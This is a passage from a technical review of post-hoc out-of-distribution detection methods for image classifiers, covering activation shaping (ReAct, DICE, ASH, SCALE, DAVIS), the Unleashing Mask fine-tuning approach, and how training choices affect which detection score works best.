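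For any one class, only some units contribute much on ID images. An OOD image can activate many of the others, which adds noise to the logit. If the contributions are independent, the variance of the logit is the sum of their variances, so removing units lowers it. This helps only if the average logits for ID and OOD images remain separated. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, the average largest logit differed between ID and OOD images by 6.7 with the full head and by 7.3 to 8.0 with various reduced heads.

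Much of the benefit seems to come from removing negative weights. Features are never negative after a ReLU, so a negative contribution always comes from a negative weight, and the most negative contributions are removed first. On ImageNet-1K, removing only the lowest 10% of contributions cut the average FPR95 from 58% to 40%, and removing 70% cut it to 35%. Removing the 70% of weights closest to zero, which keeps the large negative ones, only cut it to 53%.

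### ASH and SCALE: pruning or rescaling?

ReAct and DICE both need statistics from ID data. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed an edit called ASH that uses only the current input. Its main version, ASH-S, works as follows:

1. Find the value that 90% of the input's own features stay below.
2. Add up all the features to get Q. Set the features below that value to zero and add up the rest to get Q_p.
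3. Multiply the remaining features by exp(r), where r = Q / Q_p.
4. Compute the logits, then the energy score.

ASH-P only prunes. ASH-B prunes and then sets every remaining feature to the same value, Q divided by the number of features left.

The next table gives the original results, in percent, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, averaged over iNaturalist, textures and two collections of scenes. ODIN, the best earlier score in ReAct's comparison, had an FPR95 of 56%.

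| Method | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy before and after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy alone | 58.4 | 86.2 | – |
| ReAct | 31.4 | 93.0 | 75.1, 73.8 |
| DICE | 34.8 | 90.8 | 75.2, 73.8 |
| DICE with ReAct | 27.3 | 93.4 | – |
| ASH-P | 50.3 | 89.0 | – |
| ASH-B | 22.7 | 95.1 | 76.1, 74.1 |
| ASH-S | 22.8 | 95.1 | 76.1, 75.0 |

Djurisic and colleagues had no firm explanation for these results and invited other researchers to find one. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, concluded that rescaling improves detection and pruning harms it. Their method, SCALE, computes r in the same way but multiplies all the original features by exp(r), without setting any to zero.

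Suppose pruning keeps only one of the four features in the example from the start of the section. For the ID input, Q is 4 and Q_p is 1, so r is 4. For the OOD input, Q is 7.5 and Q_p is 6, so r is 1.25.

| Edit | ID logit | OOD logit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 7.5 |
| Pruning only (ASH-P) | 1 | 6 |
| Pruning and rescaling (ASH-S) | 54.6 | 20.9 |
| Rescaling only (SCALE) | 218.4 | 26.2 |

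Pruning removes three quarters of the ID logit but only a fifth of the OOD logit. Rescaling more than makes up for the larger ID loss, because r is high when activity is spread evenly over many features and low when a few spikes dominate. SCALE therefore uses the same difference as ReAct, but it boosts evenly spread activity instead of cutting off spikes. Doubling every feature leaves r unchanged, so r adds information about how evenly the activity is spread to an energy score that already reflects the activity's size.

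Xu and colleagues prove that r is larger for ID inputs than for OOD inputs at some pruning levels, provided that the features follow Gaussian distributions with negative values set to zero and that ID features have a higher mean relative to their spread. In their ImageNet-1K tests, rescaling alone improved AUROC as the percentile rose to 85, while pruning alone steadily reduced it. On near OOD data, FPR95 was 59.8% for SCALE, 62.0% for ASH-S and 68.6% for energy alone. On far OOD data, it was 16.5% for SCALE, 16.9% for ASH-S and 38.4% for energy alone, so the pruning in ASH does little harm there.

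Pruning isn't always harmful, though. In the original ASH experiments, pruning 60% of the features without rescaling lowered FPR95 from 58% to 50%. The two papers used different OOD sets, which may explain the disagreement, but in both, rescaling brought most of the gain. Djurisic and colleagues got an FPR95 of 23% when they rescaled by exp(r) and 37% when they rescaled by r.

Using one pruning threshold from the training data for all inputs raised FPR95 to 55%. This is probably because an input with weak features then has few values above the threshold, which makes its r large and raises its score when it should be low.

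### DAVIS: using what averaging removes

The edits above start from features that have already lost some information. The last convolutional layer of a network like ResNet-50 produces a small grid of values for each unit, one value per region of the picture, and the network averages each grid into a single feature. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, go back to the grids:

1. For each unit, compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of its grid.
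2. Use μ + γσ as the feature, where γ is a chosen constant. A second version uses the largest value in the grid instead.
3. Pass the new features to another method, such as SCALE or the nearest-neighbor score.

The grids (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 4) both have a mean of 1, but with γ = 0.5 their new features are 1 and 1.87. This may help because a familiar object part, such as a horse's ear, matches a learned pattern strongly in one place, while an unfamiliar texture may match it weakly everywhere. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the gap between ID pictures and textures was consistently larger for the units' maximum values than for their means. This is consistent with ReAct, because ReAct limits units that are too active compared with the others, while DAVIS uses the contrast between regions within one unit's grid.

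On that network, adding the maximum version to DICE cut the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 31% to 10%. The average for SCALE was 22%. The table gives the average FPR95 over five far OOD sets for networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The DAVIS column shows results for μ + γσ combined with SCALE on ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, and with nearest neighbors on the other two networks.

| Network | Energy | ReAct | DICE | ASH-S | SCALE | Nearest neighbors | DAVIS |
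| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 59.1 | 34.6 | 39.7 | 25.9 | 24.8 | 64.2 | 22.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 80.5 | 59.1 | 97.9 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 78.2 | 47.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 50.3 | 51.6 | 58.8 | 54.5 | 49.0 | 67.2 | 39.4 |
| Swin-B | 78.5 | 59.4 | 89.0 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 69.1 | 37.2 |

On ResNet-50, DAVIS improves on SCALE by only two points. In a separate comparison on that network, it did 4.5 points worse than *AdaSCALE* (2025), an adaptive version of SCALE. Its advantage is much larger on the newer networks, although Hassan and colleagues chose the best method to pair with DAVIS on each network, which somewhat inflates its results. Near OOD inputs remain hard to detect. On three near sets, DAVIS lowered the best FPR95 on Swin-B from 79% to 59%, but the best FPR95 on ResNet-50 stayed above 75%.

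The older edits lose their advantage on some of these networks and can even do worse than chance. On Swin-B, a transformer, ASH-S had an AUROC of 17%, which means that OOD inputs usually scored higher than ID inputs. GEN, which only needs the softmax probabilities, reached an FPR95 of 50% on the same network and beat all four older edits.

Hassan and colleagues attribute the failures to layer normalization, which replaces batch normalization in Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, and to activation functions smoother than ReLU. These functions allow negative features, which can cancel positive ones in Q, so r no longer measures how evenly the activity is spread. Negative features can't be the whole explanation, because SCALE still lowered FPR95 from 71% to 56% on a ResNet-18 that Hassan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with tanh, which also gives negative values. Even on ResNet-50, the gains depend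 on the training recipe. Krumpl and colleagues found that ReAct and SCALE performed markedly worse on versions trained for higher accuracy.

### Choosing the settings and predicting the class

Each edit has a setting that someone must choose. The values below are for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K.

| Method | Setting | Value | Data used to choose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | Percentile of ID activations at which to clip | 90 | Images of random noise |
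| DICE | Share of head weights to remove | 70% | Images of random noise |
| ASH-S | Share of each input's features to prune | 90% | No separate validation set described |
| SCALE | Percentile used to compute r | 85 | OOD validation images |
| DAVIS | γ | 0.5 | ID images with added noise |

Under the rules in the first section, SCALE's figures belong with those of methods tuned on OOD validation data. ASH's best figures may partly reflect tuning on the test sets, since Djurisic and colleagues report the percentages that performed best. Tuning on noise is fairer because anyone can generate noise, and it worked well for ReAct and DICE. The 90th percentile chosen this way for ReAct was also the best of the seven tried on the real OOD sets, and the 70% chosen for DICE gave an FPR95 within 0.2 points of the best. But those sets contained mostly far OOD data, so these results don't show that tuning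 on noise would give good settings for near OOD inputs.

A poor setting can make detection worse than leaving the features unedited. Clipping at the 65th percentile instead of the 90th raised ReAct's FPR95 from 31% to 75%, compared with 58% for the energy score without clipping.

The edited features can be used only for scoring, while the class is predicted from the unedited ones. Djurisic and colleagues present using one pass for both tasks as an advantage and say that ASH preserves accuracy better than ReAct. They compare ReAct's 73.8% with an unedited accuracy of 76.1%, but *ReAct* reports an unedited accuracy of 75.1%. Relative to each paper's own baseline, accuracy falls by 1.3 points with ReAct, 1.2 with ASH-S and 2.0 with ASH-B.

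SCALE avoids this loss of accuracy because it multiplies all the features by the same positive number. This keeps the classes in the same order, except that the head's constants b_k are not scaled and could change a very close decision. In Xu and colleagues' test, accuracy stayed at 76.18%.

For the other edits, it is better to use the edited features only for the score and to predict the class with the original features and head, as Sun and colleagues and Sun and Li both suggest. This leaves ID accuracy on accepted inputs unchanged. It adds little computation because only the head has to run twice. Hassan and colleagues do this for DAVIS and report an increase of less than 0.1% for a ResNet-50.

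## Recovering detection ability that later training hides

Every score and edit so far works on the network as it stood when training ended. Post-hoc research usually starts from this final checkpoint because it is the one developers publish, and leaving its weights alone preserves its ID accuracy. Developers chose it because it classifies well, usually without checking whether an earlier checkpoint detected OOD inputs better. Most had no OOD data to check with, and they could not have seen a difference in the training loss or ID accuracy.

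### An earlier checkpoint can detect better

Zhu and colleagues trained a DenseNet-101 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, and measured the energy score's FPR95 on three OOD datasets during training. FPR95 fell to a good level by around epoch 60, then tended to rise until the end of training. They also found an intermediate checkpoint that did better than the final one on CIFAR-100, with a WideResNet, and under four different schedules for lowering the learning rate.

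The loss on CIFAR-10 test images was still falling after epoch 60, so this isn't overfitting in the usual sense, in which a classifier gets worse on new ID data. A developer watching that loss would have seen no reason to stop training.

*Average of Pruning* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports the same effect in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with images of scenes as OOD inputs. AUROC rose while training and test error both fell, then declined once training error was close to zero, even though test error was still falling. Near the end of training, accuracy stabilized but AUROC swung sharply from one checkpoint to the next. Small random changes to the final weights were enough to cause these swings, which also appeared with ODIN and energy scores.

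The swings make it harder to compare the best checkpoint with the last one, because the highest point on a fluctuating curve will usually beat the last point even when there is no downward trend. Zhu and colleagues repeated their runs and saw the decline across different OOD datasets, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. Still, picking the best checkpoint by its OOD results uses information that the owner of a deployed classifier doesn't have.

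Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) found similar evidence for text in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*. They fine-tuned the pretrained language models BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa to classify reviews, newsgroup posts and questions, and tested each model at several points between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps. The models had converged by step 3,000, and the validation loss had not risen even at step 20,000. Yet longer training made detection worse for every combination of model and score except the Mahalanobis score on RoBERTa. The false positive rate worsened more than AUROC. Colombo and colleagues recommend stopping early, although fine-tuning may also harm a pretrained model in other ways, such as by erasing general features it had learned.

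### Why later training might do harm

Zhu and colleagues blame atypical samples, the training examples that look unlike most of their class and that a network tends to fit late. Suppose the three-animal classifier still mislabels a picture of a horse taken from behind in thick fog. To fit it, the network has to raise the horse logit for patterns that are rare in other horse pictures but may appear in a picture of a truck in fog.

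Several observations fit this account. The images that the DenseNet misclassified at epoch 60 lay close to the boundary between classes, and many looked unusual. By epoch 100, the network was more confident about both ID and OOD inputs, and the energy scores of the two groups overlapped more.

To test this more directly, Zhu and colleagues took the network from epoch 60 and fine-tuned it on a few hundred training images. One version used atypical images, most of which the network still misclassified, and the other used an equal number of typical ones. They repeated this for two networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three set sizes for each combination. In all 12 comparisons, FPR95 was higher after fine-tuning on atypical images than on typical ones, by 0.5 to 14.5 points.

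The consistency is impressive, but the comparison doesn't control for how much the network's weights changed. The network already classified every typical image correctly, so those images produced small losses and probably changed the weights very little, while the atypical images would have changed them much more. Fitting atypical samples is a plausible cause of the decline, but the experiment doesn't isolate it from the size of the weight change, which may account for some of the damage.

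Cheng and colleagues offer a related explanation, in which a network with too much capacity picks up weak features that ID and OOD inputs have in common. They illustrate it with a model of two ID classes. One "special" feature averages +1 for one class, −1 for the other and 0 for OOD inputs. Each of d "common" features averages +η or −η, for ID and OOD inputs alike, where η is small. The best classifier for the two classes is

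f(x) = x_1 + η Σ_i x_i

where x_1 is the special feature and the sum runs over the common ones. The sign of f gives the class and its absolute value serves as the score. Every common feature helps a little with classification, but none of them differs between ID and OOD inputs.

Cheng and colleagues count how many OOD inputs pass a fixed threshold. This exaggerates the harm, because common features increase the scores of ID inputs as well. AUROC avoids the problem. With their values of η = 0.01 and a variance of 1 for every feature, the model gives these results:

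| Common features | Accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 84% | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 92% | 0.67 |
| 50,000 | 99% | 0.61 |

Accuracy keeps improving while AUROC rises slightly and then falls. Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in real networks as they widened a WideResNet, so network size seems to matter as well as training length.

### How Unleashing Mask works

Someone who receives a finished network rarely gets its earlier checkpoints too. Zhu and colleagues designed Unleashing Mask (UM) to move the finished network back towards its earlier state, using its own training data:

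1. Make a copy of the network. In each layer of the copy, pick a small share of the weights at random, for example 2.5%, and set them to zero.
2. Run training data through the damaged copy and compute its average classification loss. This number is the target.
3. Return to the original network, with all its weights in place, and fine-tune it to minimize |loss − target| + target.

Randomly removing weights gives an estimate of how high the loss would be if the network had not fitted its atypical samples. The network fits these samples only weakly, so they tend to be the first it gets wrong when some weights are missing. Zhu and colleagues found that removing a few weights mostly caused errors on pictures with unclear outlines and busy backgrounds, while removing more also caused errors on simple ones. Removing the smallest weights, as ordinary pruning does, did not separate the two kinds of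 picture.

The pseudocode for the first step in Zhu and colleagues' paper contradicts the text. They use a "mask ratio" of 97.5% for CIFAR-10, and the pseudocode would keep only the other 2.5% of the weights. The ratio must be the share of weights kept, because the resulting target loss was 0.10. A network with only 2.5% of its weights would probably have a loss closer to 2.3, which is what guessing evenly among ten classes gives.

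The formula in the third step reverses the direction of training whenever the loss is below the target. With a target of 0.6, the value used for ImageNet, a finished network with a loss of 0.05 has an objective of 0.55 + 0.6 = 1.15. Raising the loss to 0.08 lowers the objective to 1.12, so minimizing the objective makes the classifier slightly worse on its training data. If the loss overshoots to 0.7, the objective is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, and the next updates reduce the loss again. The loss should settle near 0.6. The "+ target" at the end is a constant and does not affect the updates.

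Raising the average loss at first has the strongest effect on the images the network has fitted least securely. When an image's correct class has a probability of 0.999, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's logit is only 0.001 in size, compared with 0.3 when the probability is 0.7. The updates should therefore affect atypical samples most, without anyone having to identify them.

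But the objective depends only on the average loss, so reaching the target doesn't show whether the network has forgotten a small group of images or become less confident on all of them. An average of 0.6 can come from a loss of 6 on one image in ten and almost zero on the rest, or from a probability of 0.55 for the correct class on every image.

### A mask that leaves the classifier alone

To keep the classifier's answers unchanged, the second version, UM Adopts Pruning (UMAP), learns a mask over the frozen weights:

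1. Compute the target loss with a randomly damaged copy, as in UM.
2. Give each weight an adjustable number, random at first. In each layer, keep the weights with the highest numbers and switch off the rest.
3. Train these numbers, and so the choice of weights to keep, until the masked network's loss is close to the target.
4. For a new input, compute the OOD score with the masked network and predict the class with the full one.

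The price is a second pass through the whole network for every input, not just through the head.

The improvement depends on the target loss. When Zhu and colleagues learned a mask with the ordinary classification loss instead, detection was no better than with the original network, whether they pruned 20%, 50% or 80% of the weights. With the target loss, a wide range of pruning rates improved detection.

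### Gains and costs

The main results are for the energy score on DenseNet-101, averaged over seven OOD datasets. All values are percentages.

| ID data | Network | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 42.69 | 92.07 | 94.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | UM | 33.29 | 93.73 | 92.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | UMAP | 30.71 | 93.97 | 94.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 78.46 | 76.29 | 74.86 |
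| CIFAR-100 | UM | 74.05 | 76.22 | 64.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | UMAP | 72.21 | 75.57 | 74.86 |

On CIFAR-10, both versions clearly help, and UM lowers accuracy by little more than one point. UM also works quickly, with an FPR95 already at 33.0% after 20 epochs of fine-tuning instead of 100.

The results differed on CIFAR-100, where FPR95 fell by four to six points but AUROC didn't improve, and UM reduced accuracy by ten points. The target there was 1.20, twelve times the CIFAR-10 target, so the network had to forget much more. On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, however, UMAP lowered FPR95 from 81.4% to 68.2% and raised AUROC from 74.0% to 77.4%. UM improved both measures less and reduced accuracy from 75% to 59%.

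UM's effect also differed between near and far OOD data, which the averages don't show. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, UM lowered FPR95 from 57% to 42% on textures and from 59% to 46% on plants and animals. On CIFAR-100 pictures, the nearest of the OOD sets, FPR95 stayed at 55% and AUROC fell from 89.0% to 88.3%. UM did more harm with the datasets reversed, lowering the AUROC of the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 from 75.3% to 66.1% on CIFAR-10 pictures. UMAP on the WideResNet did even worse in this test, with an FPR95 of 94%, close to the 95% that accepting inputs at random would give.

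A likely reason is that telling a known class from a similar new one takes the same fine distinctions that a network learns late in training. Forgetting them makes it harder to detect an OOD input that resembles a known class, such as a donkey, but not one as different as a brick wall.

For ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues started from a standard pretrained ResNet-50. UM lowered the energy score's average FPR95 from 57.45% to 47.29%, and UMAP lowered it to 54.96%. UMAP's average combines a drop from 49% to 33% on iNaturalist with a rise from 50% to 64% on textures. With ODIN, UMAP did better than UM, lowering FPR95 from 51.3% to 40.9%. The comparison doesn't list ID accuracy, an important omission for UM given the CIFAR-100 result.

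Editing activations seems to improve detection more on this kind of network, and with less computation. ASH-S, for example, needs no training and more than halved the energy score's FPR95 on the same four types of OOD data. The two approaches can be combined, but their gains are not additive. When Zhu and colleagues applied ASH-S to their CIFAR-10 DenseNet, FPR95 was 25.9% without UM, 23.9% with UM and 26.0% with UMAP. On CIFAR-100, UM still lowered FPR95 from 61.8% to 56.6%, but accuracy was again about ten points lower.

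### Would ordinary regularization do the same?

If the last part of training reduces detection ability, simpler remedies might work, such as stopping earlier or making memorization harder. Zhu and colleagues compared several on CIFAR-10. Weight decay penalizes large weights, and dropout switches off random units during training. The DenseNet results in this table come from a separate set of runs, so they are comparable only with the table's own baseline. Each cell gives FPR95, AUROC and ID accuracy for the energy score.

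| Remedy | DenseNet-101 | WideResNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.3 / 92.7 / 93.7 | 58.5 / 87.7 / 93.9 |
| Early stopping at the best accuracy | 37.8 / 92.8 / 93.7 | 67.6 / 88.1 / 94.0 |
| Weight decay of 0.01 | 47.6 / 90.9 / 92.1 | 50.2 / 89.8 / 93.2 |
| Dropout of 0.3 | 51.2 / 90.5 / 90.1 | 52.2 / 89.7 / 93.2 |
| UM | 33.7 / 93.6 / 92.8 | 40.4 / 91.7 / 92.7 |
| UMAP | 36.1 / 93.2 / 93.7 | 50.2 / 88.8 / 93.9 |

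UM had the best detection results on both networks. UMAP's advantage is less clear, because on the WideResNet ordinary weight decay matched its FPR95 and had a higher AUROC, though it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The same weight decay made the DenseNet considerably worse, so it isn't a dependable substitute.

Early stopping did little for the DenseNet and raised the WideResNet's FPR95 by nine points, but the only rule tested was choosing the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy. That rule will usually select a late checkpoint, since accuracy keeps improving after detection has peaked. A developer who has saved checkpoints could instead choose the one whose training loss is closest to UM's target, though this might not work as well as UM. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues found that training with UM's objective gave better detection than even the best intermediate checkpoint of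 ordinary training. If that holds more widely, UM does more than recover the detection ability the model had earlier in training.

### Where outliers enter after all

UM's updates use only ID data, but Zhu and colleagues chose the mask ratio with OOD validation data. They report using house numbers for validation in the ImageNet experiment and Tiny ImageNet in the CIFAR settings. By the definitions in the first section, these results are tuned with OOD validation data, and that section's description of UM as fully outlier-free applies only to the training.

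House numbers are also one of the seven datasets in the CIFAR averages. If they influenced the CIFAR settings as well, the averages would be too favorable. Without them, the CIFAR-10 averages are 42.1% for the original network, 34.0% for UM and 33.3% for UMAP, so most of the improvement remains.

The exact ratio may not matter much on CIFAR-10, where keeping anywhere from 96% to 99% of the WideResNet's weights gave better detection than the original network. On ImageNet, targets below 0.6 also helped. Someone without OOD data could try a ratio in this range and check how much ID accuracy drops. But ID data alone would not reveal the harm to near-OOD detection seen on CIFAR-100.

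Zhu and colleagues also present a theorem to explain why forgetting should help. An ordinary classifier has never seen an outlier, so they assume that its detection ability could have come from training on a "virtual" outlier distribution. They model ID features as a Gaussian with mean μ and virtual outliers as one with mean −μ. They also assume that the masking is linked to the gap between the virtual outliers and real OOD inputs. Under these assumptions, an upper bound on the false positive rate falls as the gap shrinks.

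The theorem assumes that forgetting atypical samples makes the virtual outliers more like real OOD inputs, but a theory of UM would have to prove this. A lower upper limit also doesn't guarantee a lower false positive rate. For both reasons, the support for UM comes from the experiments.

### Averaging and pruning during training

Cheng and colleagues treat the swings and the decline as separate problems. To reduce the swings, they average the network's weights over the later part of training, counting each checkpoint equally. This adds almost no overhead and makes AUROC much steadier, but the averaged network's AUROC still declines as training continues.

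They address the decline by pruning. After training, they remove the 20% of weights closest to zero, reset the others to their values from early in training, and train again. Nine rounds of this leave about 13% of the weights. Detection declined less in the smaller networks, as the account of surplus common features predicts. Removing random weights instead made detection worse, and continuing from the trained weights worked less well than resetting them.

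With both changes, the maximum logit's FPR95 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 fell from 35.1% to 25.8%, and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Unlike UM, the combination improved near-OOD detection between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in both directions. The improvement was much smaller for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the energy score's AUROC rose by at most about one point on each of three datasets.

Repeated pruning requires training the network about ten times, so it doesn't help someone who can't retrain. Anyone who has kept several late checkpoints can average them instead. Averaging makes it less likely that the deployed weights come from a low point in detection performance, but it won't recover an earlier peak.

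### Do better classifiers make better detectors?

All this seems to contradict a well-known result. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found that more accurate classifiers tended to be better at detecting new classes, though they had expected that very accurate ones might be too specialized in their own classes to do so. Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95 across three training methods and the standard benchmarks.

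That figure pools several datasets, so it partly reflects how a difficult dataset lowers both numbers. Their ImageNet experiment is better evidence because every network had the same task. Across many kinds of network, the correlation was 0.88 for new classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

Vaze and colleagues also improved detection by training for longer. They trained a small network on 20 Tiny ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 180. Going from 100 epochs to 600, with stronger data augmentation and other refinements, raised accuracy from 64.3% to 84.2% and the maximum logit's AUROC from 69.6% to 83.0%. The step from 200 to 600 epochs, which also changed the learning-rate schedule, raised AUROC from 76.6% to 78.2%.

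Zhu and colleagues answer that the two findings concern different comparisons. Vaze and colleagues compare finished models with one another, whereas the decline appears between stages of a single model. Both patterns can hold at once, as with these CIFAR-10 results for the energy score:

| Network | Accuracy and FPR95, original | Accuracy and FPR95, after UM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-101 | 94.01 / 42.69 | 92.80 / 33.29 |
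| WideResNet | 93.86 / 58.47 | 92.68 / 40.40 |

The more accurate network is the better detector in both columns, yet each network detects better after losing some accuracy. Two networks whose accuracy differs by 0.15 points can't confirm a general trend, but they show that both patterns can occur together.

The distinction doesn't fully resolve the question of longer training. A 600-epoch run uses a different learning-rate schedule from a 200-epoch run, so it isn't the same run continued for longer. Strong augmentation also changes the images at every pass, which makes individual images harder to memorize. Perhaps the number of epochs matters less than how closely the network has fitted its atypical samples, which neither comparison measures directly.

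The type of OOD input probably matters too. Vaze and colleagues tested mainly on new classes from the same or similar collections, which are near OOD, and their ImageNet correlation was stronger for the similar classes. UM improved detection on far OOD data, but on near OOD data it made no difference or made detection worse. Late training may well improve near OOD detection while harming far OOD detection. The decline that Colombo and colleagues saw in text models doesn't show whether near OOD detection improves, because it happened mostly on OOD data from other datasets and tasks.

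The effect of early training is less disputed. A network needs enough training to develop the detection signal before further training can obscure it. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, Vaze and colleagues found that known and new classes started with features of about the same length, and that the features of known classes then grew much more. Most papers on detecting new classes had quoted a baseline AUROC of 57.7% for Tiny ImageNet, which came from networks trained for only 30 epochs. With 100 epochs, the same softmax score reached 68.9%.

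### Does neural collapse help or harm?

Neural collapse raises a similar puzzle because it grows stronger as training continues. If it improves detection, the last checkpoint should be the best. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* reports that stronger collapse is associated with better detection. In a VGG17 (an older type of image network) trained on 100 ImageNet classes, layers with tighter class clusters detected OOD inputs better, with a correlation of 0.77.

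This correlation, too, compares different things at a single point in training, in this case layers. Later layers have tighter clusters, but they also differ in other ways, such as how closely their features relate to the classes. The correlation can't show what would happen to the last layer if training continued.

The researchers also built networks designed to collapse. They inserted two layers between the feature layers and the head, with weights frozen in the evenly spaced arrangement typical of collapse. They rescaled the output of these layers to a fixed length and added a loss term that keeps the earlier features spread out. The energy score's FPR95, averaged over eight OOD datasets, fell from 94.9% to 65.1% for VGG17 and from 97.4% to 69.7% for ResNet-18.

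Those are large gains over very weak baselines, since accepting inputs at random gives an FPR95 of 95%. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from collapse. For a small vision transformer, FPR95 fell from 90.2% to 83.2% even though the clusters became slightly looser. Among three designs for the frozen layers in VGG17, the one with the loosest clusters had the lowest FPR95. The one with the tightest clusters had the second lowest, at 69.7%, and the one in between had a much higher FPR95 of 87.4%.

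Collapse and the decline in detection could have a common cause. To map every training image of a horse to one point, a network must also map the foggy and half-hidden horses there, and the patterns it learns for doing so may move some OOD inputs there too. Tight clusters would then help detection as long as they form from typical samples, but tightening them further to include atypical ones would hurt it. None of these experiments tests that idea, which would require tracking collapse and detection together through a single training run.

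The frozen layers have to be in place before training starts, so they can't improve a classifier that is already trained. For a trained classifier, UM and UMAP remain the more relevant options, mainly where the expected OOD inputs look quite different from the known classes.

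## Choosing a score for a given model without outlier data

Scores that did well on one network in the earlier sections often did badly on another, as energy did on two CIFAR-10 networks. Someone with one finished classifier has to pick a score before seeing any OOD input, so it would help to know which properties of the classifier determine how well each score works.

### One architecture, 56 ways to train it

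Krumpl and colleagues isolated the effect of the training method by collecting 56 networks with the same architecture (ResNet-50) and training data (ImageNet-1K). These were the original baseline, 15 from a series on adversarial training, 22 trained with different kinds of data augmentation, 7 that learned their features by contrastive or self-supervised methods, 10 trained with modern recipes for high accuracy, and one with frozen random filters. They ran 21 detectors on each network with eight OOD sets: two near, three far, two extreme and one synthetic.

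Averaged over all detectors and OOD sets, AUROC rose with ID accuracy up to the baseline's accuracy of 76.2% (rank correlation 0.38) and fell slightly above it (−0.08). The correlation over all 56 networks was 0.04, which hides both trends.

The rising part consists mostly of adversarially trained networks, which are trained on images altered to fool them and lose accuracy as a result. The least accurate of them had an ID accuracy of 54.6% and an average AUROC of 70.6%, compared with 75.9% and 88.9% for the network in the same series trained without altered images. So the rise may reflect adversarial training more than accuracy in general.

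Above the baseline, the average trend matters less than the differences between recipes:

| Recipe | ID accuracy | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial series, no altered pictures | 75.9 | 88.9 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 89.7 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 74.3 |

AugMix combines several distorted versions of one picture. MixUp blends two pictures and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the patch's area. TorchVision 2 uses both MixUp and CutMix, along with stronger augmentation, averaged weights and label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes. AugMix and MixUp produced equally accurate classifiers that differ by almost six points of AUROC, so accuracy can't explain the difference in detection.

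Vaze and colleagues found a close link between classification accuracy and detection performance on ImageNet, but they varied the architecture and compared only a few scores.

### Matching the detector to the network

Krumpl and colleagues divided the variance in AUROC among its possible causes. The type of OOD data accounted for 34%, the choice of network alone for 10%, and the choice of detector alone for 7%. The interaction between network and detector accounted for 21%. It is large because the detectors' ranking changes from network to network. It would be zero if the gap between any two detectors, such as SCALE and GRAM, were the same on every network. Without the near OOD sets, on which most detectors struggle, the interaction's share rose to about a third.

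This makes a detector's average rank a poor guide for a single network. SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, 5.2 out of 21, and GRAM came second with 6.5. But SCALE's results varied widely, while GRAM's average AUROC was only 1.7 points below its result on the baseline network, and fDBD's was 2.2 points below. SCALE, ASH and ReAct all had their best or nearly best results on the baseline network. Researchers usually develop and test detectors on that network, so these methods have probably become specialized to it.

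The ranking also favors detectors with settings to tune, because Krumpl and colleagues used OOD validation data to retune them for every network. For SCALE, this meant picking the best of seven percentiles. Someone without outlier data can't tune this way and should expect somewhat worse results from SCALE, ASH and ReAct. GRAM and the relative Mahalanobis distance had nothing to tune in this comparison.

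### Familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong

A score can also separate ID inputs that the classifier labels correctly from those it mislabels. The table gives AUROC for three scores, averaged over the 56 networks and the four types of OOD data. The last column shows how well each score separates correct from incorrect classifications on ID inputs.

| Score | Correct ID against OOD | Misclassified ID against OOD | Correct against misclassified ID |
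| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 90.7 | 67.7 | 84.8 |
| Nearest neighbors | 89.1 | 84.0 | 63.2 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 89.7 | 50.0 |

The three scores perform almost equally well on correctly classified inputs. MSP does 23 points worse on misclassified inputs, because an ambiguous picture of a horse and a picture of a truck can both get a low top probability. GRAM treats correctly and incorrectly classified inputs the same way.

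Which behavior is better depends on what happens to a flagged input. If a person reviews it, MSP has the advantage of also catching many misclassified ID inputs. A system that uses GRAM needs a second score to catch these errors. If the operator wants to collect examples of new classes, GRAM is the better choice, because MSP also flags difficult images of known classes.

Detectors do more than find errors, however. On the baseline network, all 21 beat chance at telling misclassified ID inputs from OOD inputs.

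### Why mixed labels weaken some scores

In ordinary training, longer feature vectors keep lowering the loss, but mixed and smoothed labels remove this effect. Suppose label smoothing sets the target for a horse picture to 0.9 for horse and 0.05 each for cat and dog. The loss is then lowest when the horse logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9. A larger gap raises the loss, so training no longer pushes the network to keep strengthening the features of familiar pictures.

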